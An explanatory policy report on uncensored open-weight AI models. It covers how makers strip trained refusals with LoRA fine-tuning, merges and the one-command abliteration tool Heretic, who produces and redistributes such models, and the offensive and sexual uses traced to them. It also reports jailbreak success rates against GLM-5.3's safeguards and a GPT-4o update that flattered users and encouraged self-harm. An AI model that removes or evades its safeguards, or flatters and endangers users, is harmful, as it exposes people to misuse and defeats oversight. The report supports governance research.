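# Safety obligations for individual fine-tuners and hobbyist model builders

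## What are uncensored fine-tunes, merges and LoRAs?

Uncensored fine-tunes are altered copies of AI models that companies have released to the public. Someone downloads a model, trains it further so that it stops refusing requests for harmful or explicit material, and uploads the result for others to use. A merge combines two or more models into one. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that changes what a larger model produces. Many of the people who make these files are hobbyists who work alone and under pseudonyms. Much of their work has nothing to do with refusals, since the same methods can teach a model a minority language or the conventions of legal drafting. The safety obligations these people could carry, and whether those obligations would matter, depend a good deal on how the files are made and how many people handle them.

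### Open weights and trained refusals

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts them at the centre of the argument over openness because they hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can change the model without paying for the original training again.

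An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. "Open source" requires more than downloadable weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale of access. At the closed end, people can use a model only through a company's app or by sending it requests from their own software. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's computers. Others release the weights for download, and the most open release the weights, data and code with no restrictions on use. Meta's Llama models are open-weight but not open source, because Meta withholds the training code and attaches a restrictive licence.

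Most laboratories put a model through safety training before release. In one common method, people's feedback on sample answers is used to train a second model, whose scores then guide the training of the first. Another method adjusts the model's weights directly, using examples of better and worse answers. Both give the model a tendency to refuse certain requests, such as one for a phishing email. Companies that run models online also add separate filters that screen requests and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who has the model's files can trivially switch these filters off. That leaves the trained refusal, which is stored in a file the user can edit.

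An uncensored model is one whose maker has deliberately removed or weakened its tendency to refuse certain requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) distinguishes this from jailbreaking, where a user words a prompt to get past the safeguards of an intact model. Users of an uncensored model don't need such prompts. A company can patch its model against a jailbreak, but the change to an uncensored model is permanent for everyone who runs that copy.

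The original developer cannot take the weights back either. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, then restored the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which users were downloading more than three million times a month. A website hosting the weights can still delete its own copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts that as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a motivated person can get round it if anyone has kept the file or posted it elsewhere.

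### How people modify a model, and what it costs

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces a file as large as the original. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) estimates that this takes roughly 80 to 120 gigabytes of graphics memory for a model with 7 billion weights, much more than gaming cards have.

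LoRA avoids this problem. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, a LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns two thin grids, B and A, whose product it adds to W: W′ = W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536. The LoRA is a small file that does nothing without the base model, but its maker can also add it to the base model's weights and publish the complete model.

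These savings make it possible to fine-tune a model on a home computer. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports that LoRA on a 7-billion-weight model used up to 19.1 gibibytes of graphics memory, a tight fit on a 24-gigabyte consumer card. QLoRA, a variant that stores the base model in compressed form, needed about 10 gibibytes for the same model and 12.4 for one twice the size. Cheaper consumer cards have 6 to 12 gigabytes, according to *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025), so those with the most memory can just about fit the smaller model using QLoRA.

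*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Sokhansanj describes another team that needed 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously rejected. Both teams were skilled researchers who needed little computing to modify models that are now old, and a beginner would not necessarily spend the same amount. Running and fine-tuning the largest models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026).

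Refusals can also weaken by accident. Qi and colleagues, whose work *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also cites, found that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can degrade safety training. Someone who only wanted a better cooking assistant may therefore publish a model that refuses less than its parent did, without noticing. A rule triggered by weakened refusals would apply to that person as well as to people who remove refusals deliberately, unless it also depended on intent.

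Abliteration removes refusals without retraining. As a model processes text, it stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that refusal depends on a particular direction in that space of numbers. The editor changes the weights to suppress that direction, so the model no longer produces its usual refusals. The result is a complete model of the same size. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), uncensoring a model required working knowledge of its internals until late 2025, when a free program called Heretic reduced the job to a single command.

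A merge blends the weights of two or more existing models, in the simplest case by averaging them. It usually needs no training data or training run, and it too produces a complete model. Makers merge mostly to combine strengths, such as one model's reasoning and another's prose style, but the merged model can also inherit a loss of refusals or refuse even less. The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's tests was a merge, and one of its component models refused more often when tested separately, though this is a single case. Merging also raises a question of authorship, since the person who blended the models may have trained none of them.

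Repackaging changes a model's format but mostly preserves its behaviour. It usually involves quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, with some loss of accuracy. Many repackagers use the GGUF file format, which lets a computer split the model between its graphics card and its ordinary memory. This is slower, but it lets the model run on machines whose graphics cards are too small to hold it.

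Sokhansanj tested how well uncensoring works by giving 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied 80.0% of the time and the unmodified ones 19.2%. An AI model graded the answers, and its judgments of compliance matched a human's in 99.7% of a sample of 300, so the grading is probably reliable. The sample of models is small, though, and "uncensored" is a matter of degree, since the modified models still refused some requests and one unmodified model complied with 39%.

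### Image LoRAs of real people

A LoRA that depicts a named person has little in common with an uncensored text model beyond the technique. The maker of the text model removes its tendency to refuse requests, whereas the maker of the LoRA uses a set of photographs to teach an image model one person's face and body well enough to draw that person in any scene. Open image models generally have no trained refusals to remove. They are also usually smaller than text models, which makes them easier to run and alter at home.

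Uncensored text models are mostly hosted on Hugging Face. Image LoRAs became concentrated on Civitai, a site focused on image generation that banned models depicting real people in 2025.

Different laws apply to uncensored text models and LoRAs of real people because the victims differ. An uncensored text model might help someone harm another person, and the rules that could apply to its maker are mainly those on AI developers, along with the original developer's licence. A LoRA of a named woman has an identifiable subject as soon as its maker posts it, so laws on privacy, likeness and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) may apply. NCII here means sexual images of real people made without their consent. If the subject is a child, the law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) also applies. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools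 for making synthetic CSAM.

### What a hub does

A hub is a public site where users upload and download models. The largest, Hugging Face, had more than 18 million users and 3 million models when NVIDIA announced an agreement to buy it for about $12.9 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

Hugging Face's core service is storing models. Each model has a folder that keeps a history of changes, and a page, called the model card, where the uploader describes it. In its *Model(s) Release Checklist*, Hugging Face asks uploaders to state the licence, known limitations and base model. The site uses these entries for search and to build a family tree of related models. A May 2026 update from Hugging Face (2026) lists the kinds of descendant as finetune, adapter (which includes LoRAs), merge and quantization, none of which concerns refusals.

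An author can also make people request access before downloading, which Hugging Face calls gating. Meta requires users who want Llama from the site to supply personal information, accept a licence and wait up to a few days for review. But this gating applies only to Meta's own page, and Sokhansanj observes that third parties who post copies do not necessarily require a login.

A company that serves a model online runs it on its own machines and can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, add filters and withdraw a bad version. A hub distributes model files, and its staff cannot see what anyone does with them afterwards. Some hubs also host demos. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes "Spaces", small apps that run in a visitor's browser or on hardware the site lends out. While a model runs in a Space, the site has some of a serving company's powers.

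A hub is nonetheless what legal scholars call a gatekeeper, a third party that can prevent misconduct by withholding its service. Payment companies can also be gatekeepers. The usual worry about gatekeepers is displacement, where the activity they block moves elsewhere.

### One model, from laboratory to laptop

The French company Mistral released Mistral-Small-24B, a model with 24 billion weights. The maker of Dolphin, a long-running series of uncensored models, published a modified version of a Mistral model of that size as Dolphin3.0-Mistral-24B. In the model's description, the maker complains that companies such as OpenAI change their models as they please, which causes problems for businesses that build on them. The description does not dwell on forbidden topics.

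A third party, Triangle104, then posted a compressed copy as *Dolphin3.0-Mistral-24B-Q4_K_M-GGUF*, repeating the description and referring readers to the original page. Triangle104 made the copy with a conversion tool that came from the software group ggml.ai and ran as a Space on Hugging Face itself. A related Dolphin model takes up 47.2 gigabytes on Dolphin's own page, but at 4 bits per weight it would shrink to somewhere above 12 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. Triangle104's profile and models are no longer on Hugging Face, according to 10a Labs, but copies people had already downloaded are unaffected.

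The final steps are typical but not documented for this particular file. A programmer writes a chat application that fetches its model through Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs models on a user's own machine. Ollama's registry offers Dolphin models by default, so adding one takes a single command. Of the applications built on uncensored models that 10a Labs found on the code-sharing site GitHub, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. Once the application is installed, the user can chat with the model without any data leaving the laptop.

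Companies sometimes pay for uncensored models too. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned Dolphin's maker to produce an uncensored version of Mistral-Small-24B. Hobbyists then repackaged that version 73 times.

Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains like this one, often spread across several countries, make it hard to determine who is accountable for harm. Each person or company in the chain could in principle have a duty, but how much control each keeps after the files are released varies a lot.

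| Who | In this case | What they can still do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Mistral | Enforce its licence, release later models differently |
| Producer, who makes the modified model | Dolphin's maker | Correct, gate or delete the original upload |
| Commissioner | Venice.ai, for the related model | Filter or withdraw the model on its own service |
| Toolmaker | ggml.ai; the author of Heretic | Change or withdraw later versions of the tool |
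| Redistributor, who repackages and re-uploads | Triangle104 | Delete the copies, decline the next conversion |
| Hub or registry | Hugging Face, Ollama | Remove pages, close accounts |
| Application developer | The programmer on GitHub | Add filters, switch to another model |
| User | The person with the laptop | Decide what to request and what to do with the answer |

The law sometimes groups people differently. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider is the person or body that develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name. EU guidelines add the category of downstream modifier, meaning someone who changes a general-purpose model that another party released. A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tune might be either, both or neither, depending on how significant the change is and what counts as placing a model on the market.

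## Who makes and spreads uncensored models?

Two studies have tried to count the uncensored text models on Hugging Face and the accounts that post them. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* covered 8,608 repositories, the folders in which the site stores models. 10a Labs followed in September 2026 with a larger census, which separates the people who remove refusals from those who repackage the results. More than a thousand accounts do each job, but a few do a large share of the work.

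### How the two studies counted

Sokhansanj's program searched models' names, tags and descriptions for 18 terms, such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", then applied fixed rules to discard anything that wasn't a text model. By 9 September 2025 it had found the 8,608 repositories, under 1,303 accounts. Some of these probably aren't uncensored models, because one of the search terms was "roleplay", and a model built for role-playing games may still refuse harmful requests. The search also misses any uncensored model whose name, tags and description contain none of the terms.

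10a Labs found 17,727 candidates by using 55 search terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and going through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets for removing refusals, and rejected the remaining 30%.

Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgment, and the firm did not measure how many models its search missed. GPT-5's grades matched human judgment in Sokhansanj's compliance test, but deciding whether a maker meant to remove a model's refusals is a different task, and probably a harder one when the model's description is two lines long.

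| | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 9 September 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Selection | 18 search terms, then fixed rules | 55 search terms and 15 prolific accounts, then GPT-5 |
| Repositories | 8,608 | 12,360, including 178 datasets |
| Accounts | 1,303 | At least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, with some overlap |
| Separates originals from copies | No | Yes |

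The two studies used such different methods that comparing 8,608 with 12,360 reveals little about growth. Neither covers models that people share privately or post on other sites, such as the Chinese hub ModelScope.

Two other counts leave the total uncertain. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, lists 11,598 uncensored models, but its definition must be wider, because the most downloaded model on its list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral itself released. More recently, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic (the last after the Heretic program). This figure is lower than the 10a Labs total, presumably because many uploaders don't use those tags, so it isn't evidence of a decline.

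On any of these counts, uncensored models are a small part of Hugging Face. The site had 2,669,509 public models on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026), so the models in the 10a Labs census were slightly less than 0.5% of the total. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection, while one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

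Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users. Hugging Face does not publish per-user figures, and someone who rents a fresh machine each time may download the same model repeatedly. A single download may also serve one person for years or be shared among friends. Sokhansanj could not get download figures for 837 of the repositories.

### Do the models do what their names promise?

A label such as "uncensored" is only the uploader's claim. The best check on it is Sokhansanj's test, in which modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests, about four times the rate of unmodified models. 10a Labs quotes 74.1%, but that figure comes from the September 2025 preprint and has been superseded by the published article.

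Most of the requests were direct and did not use jailbreaks. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as a phishing script, rose from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least for requests that invited racist or sexist answers, perhaps because the people who build training data for uncensoring care more about removing other kinds of refusal. Larger models were not consistently more compliant, and a model with 14 billion weights ranked sixth, ahead of several much bigger ones.

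The 20 models were selected from the 8,608 by taking the strongest candidate from each family and favouring large and recent models, so they represent what a well-informed user would find better than they represent a typical upload. The test also counts a wide range of responses as "unsafe". More than a quarter of the 50 requests concern Chinese rules, and one asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. A model that writes the poem scores the same as one that explains how to make methamphetamine. The test shows convincingly that uncensoring works, but the 80% figure does not measure how dangerous the models are.

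### The producers

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models, and 61% of them had published only one. By contrast, 22 accounts made 31% of all the original models, an average of nearly 50 each.

The busiest accounts work in different ways. Since January 2024, SicariusSicariiStuff has been fine-tuning models on data with the refusals filtered out. huihui-ai has published 192 originals, 61% of them based on Chinese models. MuXodious used Heretic to process 72 model families in 79 days. That pace of nearly one a day leaves little time for testing, so a duty to evaluate models before release would burden this producer much more than someone who uploads one model a year.

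An account may belong to a team rather than one person. Sokhansanj judged from the names that most accounts belonged to individuals or small teams, and took the largest, mradermacher, for a single contributor, though mradermacher describes itself as a team. Some people in this field are publicly known, such as Georgi Gerganov, who created the software behind the GGUF format. Others can be only partly traced. Sokhansanj linked one prolific account, TheBloke, to a company registered in Britain, but could not be certain who was behind it. A regulator trying to serve legal papers on an uploader would start with the same records, unless it could get more information from the hub.

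The models that producers start from have changed too. In early 2024, 1% of the new repositories in the 10a Labs census were based on Chinese models. By the second quarter of 2025 the share was 55%, and it has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of this. Sokhansanj, using a different method, also found that Qwen's share of uncensored repositories roughly doubled after 1 March 2025, from 16.6% to 32.1%.

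10a Labs thinks producers use Qwen because it is widely available, not because they prefer Chinese models. Two of the most prolific accounts, MuXodious and DavidAU, still work mainly with Western models. But Meta's licence now covers a smaller share of new uncensored models than it did in 2024, and any attempt to control producers through licences would also have to involve Chinese companies. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker found uncensored versions of three recent Chinese models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1, on Hugging Face.

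Producers mostly choose small models. In the 10a Labs census, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, and the most common size in Sokhansanj's census was 8.1 billion. A home computer can run models of these sizes, which suggests that producers have users like themselves in mind.

### The redistributors

10a Labs found at least 1,011 accounts that repackage models other people have uncensored. Only 24% of the accounts that uncensor models also repackage other people's, so the two groups together total roughly 1,800 accounts.

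There are 2.4 copies for each original, partly because a popular model may need converting into several formats. These include GGUF, MLX (for Apple's machines) and three other common ones. Redistributors also duplicate each other's work, since nobody assigns models to them, and conversion is largely automatic. The account mradermacher, for example, runs a semi-automated system and takes requests for models on a public page, which has about 3,000 discussions. 10a Labs saw no sign that redistributors arrange any of this with producers, who may not know that the copies exist.

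The figure of 2.4 is the number of copies divided by the number of originals, and few models are close to it. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 models, an average of more than nine each. Without huihui-ai, the overall average falls below two. The count may also include copies of originals from before January 2024, which the census excludes, and this would raise the average.

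A few accounts made most of the copies:

| Redistributor | Copies | Share of all copies | How the account works |
|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | Takes public requests; describes itself as a team |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% | Picks models with uncensoring keywords in their listings |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% | Converts models of all kinds in bulk |
| mlx-community | 218 | 3% | About 4,000 members converting models for Apple machines |
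| tensorblock | 127 | 2% | Three-person automated conversion service |

The top three accounts made 52% of the copies. Two of them, mradermacher and RichardErkhov, together made 40%. These two are not fully independent, since RichardErkhov claims to belong to "Team mradermacher".

Redistributors vary widely in how much they know about the models they copy. Triangle104 sought out uncensored models. RichardErkhov has converted more than 26,000 models, of which 364, or about 1.4%, are uncensored. (10a Labs puts the proportion at 6%, which doesn't match its own totals.) A duty that applied only to people who knowingly spread uncensored models would clearly cover Triangle104 but might well not cover RichardErkhov, although both distribute the same kind of file.

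10a Labs concludes that removing producers' uploads does little to reduce availability, and that action against a few redistributors would have more effect. The first claim is convincing, at least for popular models, because the copies are under other accounts and sometimes on other sites. The second is less certain, because the firm mapped who makes the copies but did not observe what happens when one of them stops. It attributes the concentration to the redistributors' automation, request systems and teams. But the conversion tools are free, and few people may bother to convert models because mradermacher already does it for them. In that case, others could take over much of the work if it stopped.

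It is also unclear how many people use the copies. In Sokhansanj's data, 47.5% of repositories were marked as compressed, but they received only 10.1% of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) puts the share of downloads across all of Hugging Face at about 4%. Many of the 8,164 copies may therefore be largely unused.

The 10.1% figure is hard to believe, though. Sokhansanj counts 2.76 million downloads for all GGUF repositories, but 9.2 million for mradermacher alone. All seven of mradermacher's models in the compliance test were GGUF files, so most of those 9.2 million downloads should also be in the GGUF total. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy. Hugging Face's figures also exclude models downloaded from Ollama's registry. The number of copies is therefore decent evidence that a model would be hard to delete, but weak evidence that anyone is running it.

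Most downloads come from very few accounts. In Sokhansanj's data, the top five accounts received 60.6% of all downloads and the top 20 received 85.8%. The article's abstract attributes the 60.6% to the top 5% of accounts (about 65), but that must be a mistake, since the top 20 alone received far more. A rule that applied only to those 20 accounts would cover most of the measured downloads, but it would leave out nearly 1,300 other accounts, and its effect would depend on users not switching to them.

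### What a one-command tool did to output

10a Labs counted about 89 original uncensored models posted per month in the 22 months before Heretic's release in late 2025, and about 338 per month in the four and a half months after. The number of new Heretic models rose from zero in October 2025 to 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals.

The increase is about 250 models a month. Heretic accounted for 55.5% of originals in November and 54% in the first months of 2026. If its share was about 54% throughout, people made about 183 models a month with Heretic and 155 by other means. Heretic models would then make up roughly three quarters of the increase. The rest came from producers using older methods more than before, which Heretic can't directly explain.

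The estimate may be too high for several reasons. Some people who used Heretic would have uncensored a model anyway by a slower method, so their models aren't additional. The starting figure of 89 is an average over almost two years. By November 2025 the older methods alone were producing about 106 a month, so output had probably been rising before Heretic arrived. The census counts only models that were still online when 10a Labs collected its data, so models posted in 2024 and later deleted are missing from the "before" figure. A keyword search is also more likely to find a model with "heretic" in its name or tags than one with an inventive name.

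The figure for Heretic models may also be too low. The listings for 21% of originals didn't indicate the method, and another 17% were abliterated with an unnamed tool, so some of these may be Heretic models.

The increase in producers, from about 640 to more than 1,055 after the release, is harder to explain away. At the earlier pace, roughly 130 new producers would have appeared in that time, but over 400 did. Heretic's users were also more likely to continue. About 49% published one model and stopped, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning methods. Heretic users made 4.6 models each on average, though a few accounts like MuXodious must raise that number. The Heretic project offers some social reward for continuing by admitting to its Hugging Face group anyone who has published a well-received model made with the tool.

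Heretic probably caused most of the jump, and the best evidence is how abrupt the change was. If so, one person releasing a convenient program can increase the number of people a law would have to reach by more than half in under five months. The newcomers are also likely to know less about what they are doing, since Heretic takes so little expertise to use. They would find it hardest to meet a duty to understand and document the effects of a modification.

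The figures don't show that use has risen. More originals could mean that more people are running uncensored models, or that the same users have more models to choose from.

### The applications people build

10a Labs searched GitHub for programs that run, recommend or default to an uncensored model, and kept 1,643 of 44,705 candidates. General chatbots made up 37% of these, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16% each. Another 92 programs were for sexual role-play or stories. Some of the cybersecurity tools are offensive. One GitHub user maintains a hacking assistant and a malware generator, which both run an older Dolphin model that the user did not need to modify further. The instructions and tools that the user added to the model make these programs malicious.

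The firm classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include some erotic fiction. Only nine were dedicated malware generators. The firm classed all the rest as ambiguous and had no category for harmless applications, even for a document processor. As with the models, no human checked the sorting. The 25% is best read as a rough indication of how these programs present themselves.

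Most of the 1,643 programs seem to have very small audiences. Together they had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to programs they like, for an average of seven each. The 109 applications built on huihui-ai's models had more than a third of the stars. Some of the rest may still reach people who never visit GitHub, since 110 of the programs connect to the messaging service Telegram, where anyone can talk to a bot without installing a model.

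People were creating about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth picked up in mid-2025, some months before Heretic existed, so a surge in new models can't have started it. 10a Labs points to Ollama, whose registry was maturing at the time and made installation much easier. Its evidence is mostly the timing, and it did not compare these applications with those built on ordinary models, which may have multiplied just as quickly over the same period.

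The choice of models supports the Ollama explanation. Developers used the Dolphin family, which the registry offers by default, in 499 of the applications (30%). They appear to take what is easiest to install, so whoever chooses a registry's defaults has more influence over them than almost any model producer.

### Companies that sell uncensored models

Hobbyists and companies supply each other. Venice.ai, which paid Dolphin's maker for an uncensored Mistral model, sells access to 144 models, including ordinary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It charges $0.20 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) for its main uncensored model and $0.50 for one meant for role-play. It also sells access to a Chinese model modified with Heretic, a free tool made by a hobbyist.

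After hobbyists repackaged the commissioned Dolphin model, anyone with a suitable computer could run it without paying Venice.ai. 10a Labs counted 77 GitHub repositories that use either this model or the company's paid service. At least one is a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot that its sellers marketed to criminals.

Commercial hosting of uncensored models used to be rare. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a large service that gives customers access to many companies' models, in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. A year later there were businesses devoted to them. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* passes each request to one of several providers, switching to another if the first fails, and lists abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1. On its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, abliteration.ai advertises "unrestricted" models, including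 GLM-5.3, to security testers, content-moderation teams and defence contractors. These are the companies' own advertisements, and they don't show how many customers either company has.

This mix of hobby and commercial work makes it awkward to write a rule that exempts hobbyists. Dolphin's maker publishes models for free but has also taken a commission. Someone who converts that commissioned model for free is spreading a company's product. Companies also sell hobbyists' work when they host free models. A test based on whether the maker was paid would treat two nearly identical files differently.

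A test based on who operates the model would be easier to apply, since a company that runs a model on its own machines keeps the control that a producer loses. Companies can choose to give up some of that control. For example, the abliteration.ai service offers customers audits and lets them set rules for their own staff, but it retains no data by default, which would make it hard for the company to investigate misuse.

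## Why do people make them, and what harm has been traced to them?

Eric Hartford, who makes the uncensored Dolphin models, objects to having a public chatbot's refusals in a model on his own computer. In his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, he accepts that a company's public chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and he thinks OpenAI's training is "actually pretty good" for general purposes. Most of the reasons other makers give also have little to do with crime. People have nonetheless used these models in criminal services and used altered image models to make sexual pictures of real people. It is much harder to establish how much of that would have happened anyway.

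### The reasons makers give

Hartford's first complaint is that the open chat models he worked with had learned from answers written by ChatGPT, and so had picked up its refusals and, in his view, the outlook of liberal America. He wants Christians, Muslims, Republicans and Democrats to have models of their own, and argues that anyone who hopes to train in different values must start from a model without the existing values. A commenter asked how Hartford could identify biased answers automatically, and whether he would just be adding his own bias. A program can find refusals by their stock phrases, but deciding that an answer is biased takes political judgment.

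His other reasons are more practical. Novels need villains, and he regards erotic role-play as a legitimate and legal use. Someone may be curious about how bombs work without wanting to build one. Refusals could also be clumsy. The training data included one refusal, on the grounds of espionage, to do a puzzle about hiding the words "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success. He also argues from ownership, writing "It's my computer, it should do what I want" and comparing the model to his toaster, his car and his knife.

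Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, is more worried about power. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by NPR, he objects that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful permanently. He is working to keep Heretic available even if hubs remove the models people make with it. He told Stokel-Walker that the tool turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose 2024 paper made abliteration possible, said he feels "a bit torn".

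Security work is another common justification. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without refusals help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher suggested that police could use them to simulate attacks. But attackers can use the same models, and some makers advertise them for that purpose. Stokel-Walker found a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face whose makers describe it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claim to have tested it by generating working ransomware.

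The labels on thousands of models are broader evidence of why makers build them than the statements of a few spokesmen. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Zilong Lin and colleagues, used tags and descriptions to categorize the 11,598 models it counted as uncensored. Of these, 3,446 (30%) were advertised for adult role-play, 2,369 for adult storytelling, 413 (under 4%) for offensive cybersecurity, and 390 for medical advice or anatomy. One model could fall into several categories, and copies tend to repeat the original's description, so the figures partly reflect what redistributors chose to convert. Even so, they fit Hartford's account of fiction and role-play much better than the idea that makers are arming hackers.

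Refusals are a minor concern for some people. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and adapt models at home. Members wanted to get round what they saw as censorship, but they also wanted privacy, the chance to experiment, and a model that a company couldn't change or withdraw. One researcher coded all the posts. The forum's members are users of open models in general, so the findings are better evidence of why people download models than of why they remove refusals.

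Successful makers can also gain recognition and money, though this doesn't prove that they work for reward. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reports that the venture capital firm funded Hartford through a programme for open-source developers who lacked the resources to continue. Hartford also asks for donations on his home page, and Civitai users have offered bounties for image models they wanted.

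### Who makers think is responsible

Hartford ends his essay by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are with a knife or a lighter. He later asked GPT-4 to rebut the essay and published the result as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. Its main objection is that he underestimates misuse. Hartford found some validity on both sides but judged his own argument stronger "and, of course, correct".

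The closest interview research on this attitude concerns a different technology, deepfakes, which are videos that replace one person's face with another's. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 men, including developers, moderators and users of an open-source program for making deepfakes. Many believed that open-source software must be free to use for any purpose, a principle known as Freedom 0. Some saw the program as a neutral tool, and one said, "You can't blame the paint manufacturer." Many also thought that stopping work would achieve nothing because deepfakes would spread anyway.

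The same people still publicly opposed making deepfakes without consent, banned even the discussion of pornography in their project's forums, and refused technical help to anyone who wanted to make it. The project's leaders considered adding a filter for pornographic content but decided against it because they thought someone would remove it and publish a rival version, and users would move to a community with no ethical rules. One participant disagreed, arguing that most people who want to make pornography don't care how the software works, so a restriction would stop many of them even if good programmers could remove it.

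Reputation affected what the project would publicly support. Google had dropped the project from its search results, and GitHub had put the project's page behind a login. According to one leader, the public statements were a response to this, and the project adopted a code of conduct partly because GitHub required one before it would remove the login. But another leader sometimes saw from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography, and he ignored it because the reports helped him fix bugs. The software remained just as usable for the things the project opposed.

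Widder and colleagues chose this project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, so other makers may well be less scrupulous. The interviews also rely on what people said about themselves. Still, the same arguments recur among makers of uncensored models. Hartford's comparison to a knife and Weidmann's comparison of AI to a search engine both rest on the idea that the technology is a neutral tool, and Hartford also calls uncensored models inevitable. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a critic of these defences, asks whether they are "comforting fictions" that separate developers from the effects of their work.

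The deepfake project could withhold help because its program was hard to use. That approach doesn't carry over so easily, because someone running Heretic or downloading a finished model seldom needs to ask for help.

Written warnings are weak too. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) examined 265 documents that accompany open models, selected from 2,346 by a search for ethical terms. Most discussed risks only briefly, and the few suggestions for reducing them were mostly too vague to act on. The other documents probably offer less, since the search didn't select them.

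### What the models can do

Three claims about harm are easy to confuse: that a model can cause harm, that people use it to cause harm, and that the harm would not have happened without it. The evidence is strongest for the first. Sokhansanj's test showed that uncensored models comply with most unsafe requests, but compliance matters more when the model is good at the task.

One example is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had trained specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that the safeguards included training the model to reject malicious tasks and screening risky requests.

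Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, without human help. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Anthropic's own protected models. Stokel-Walker reports that, in the same research, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers had removed its safety restrictions.

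Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open release is dangerous. But others reached similar conclusions about the model's abilities. A US government testing centre rated it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, used the model to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use these abilities too.

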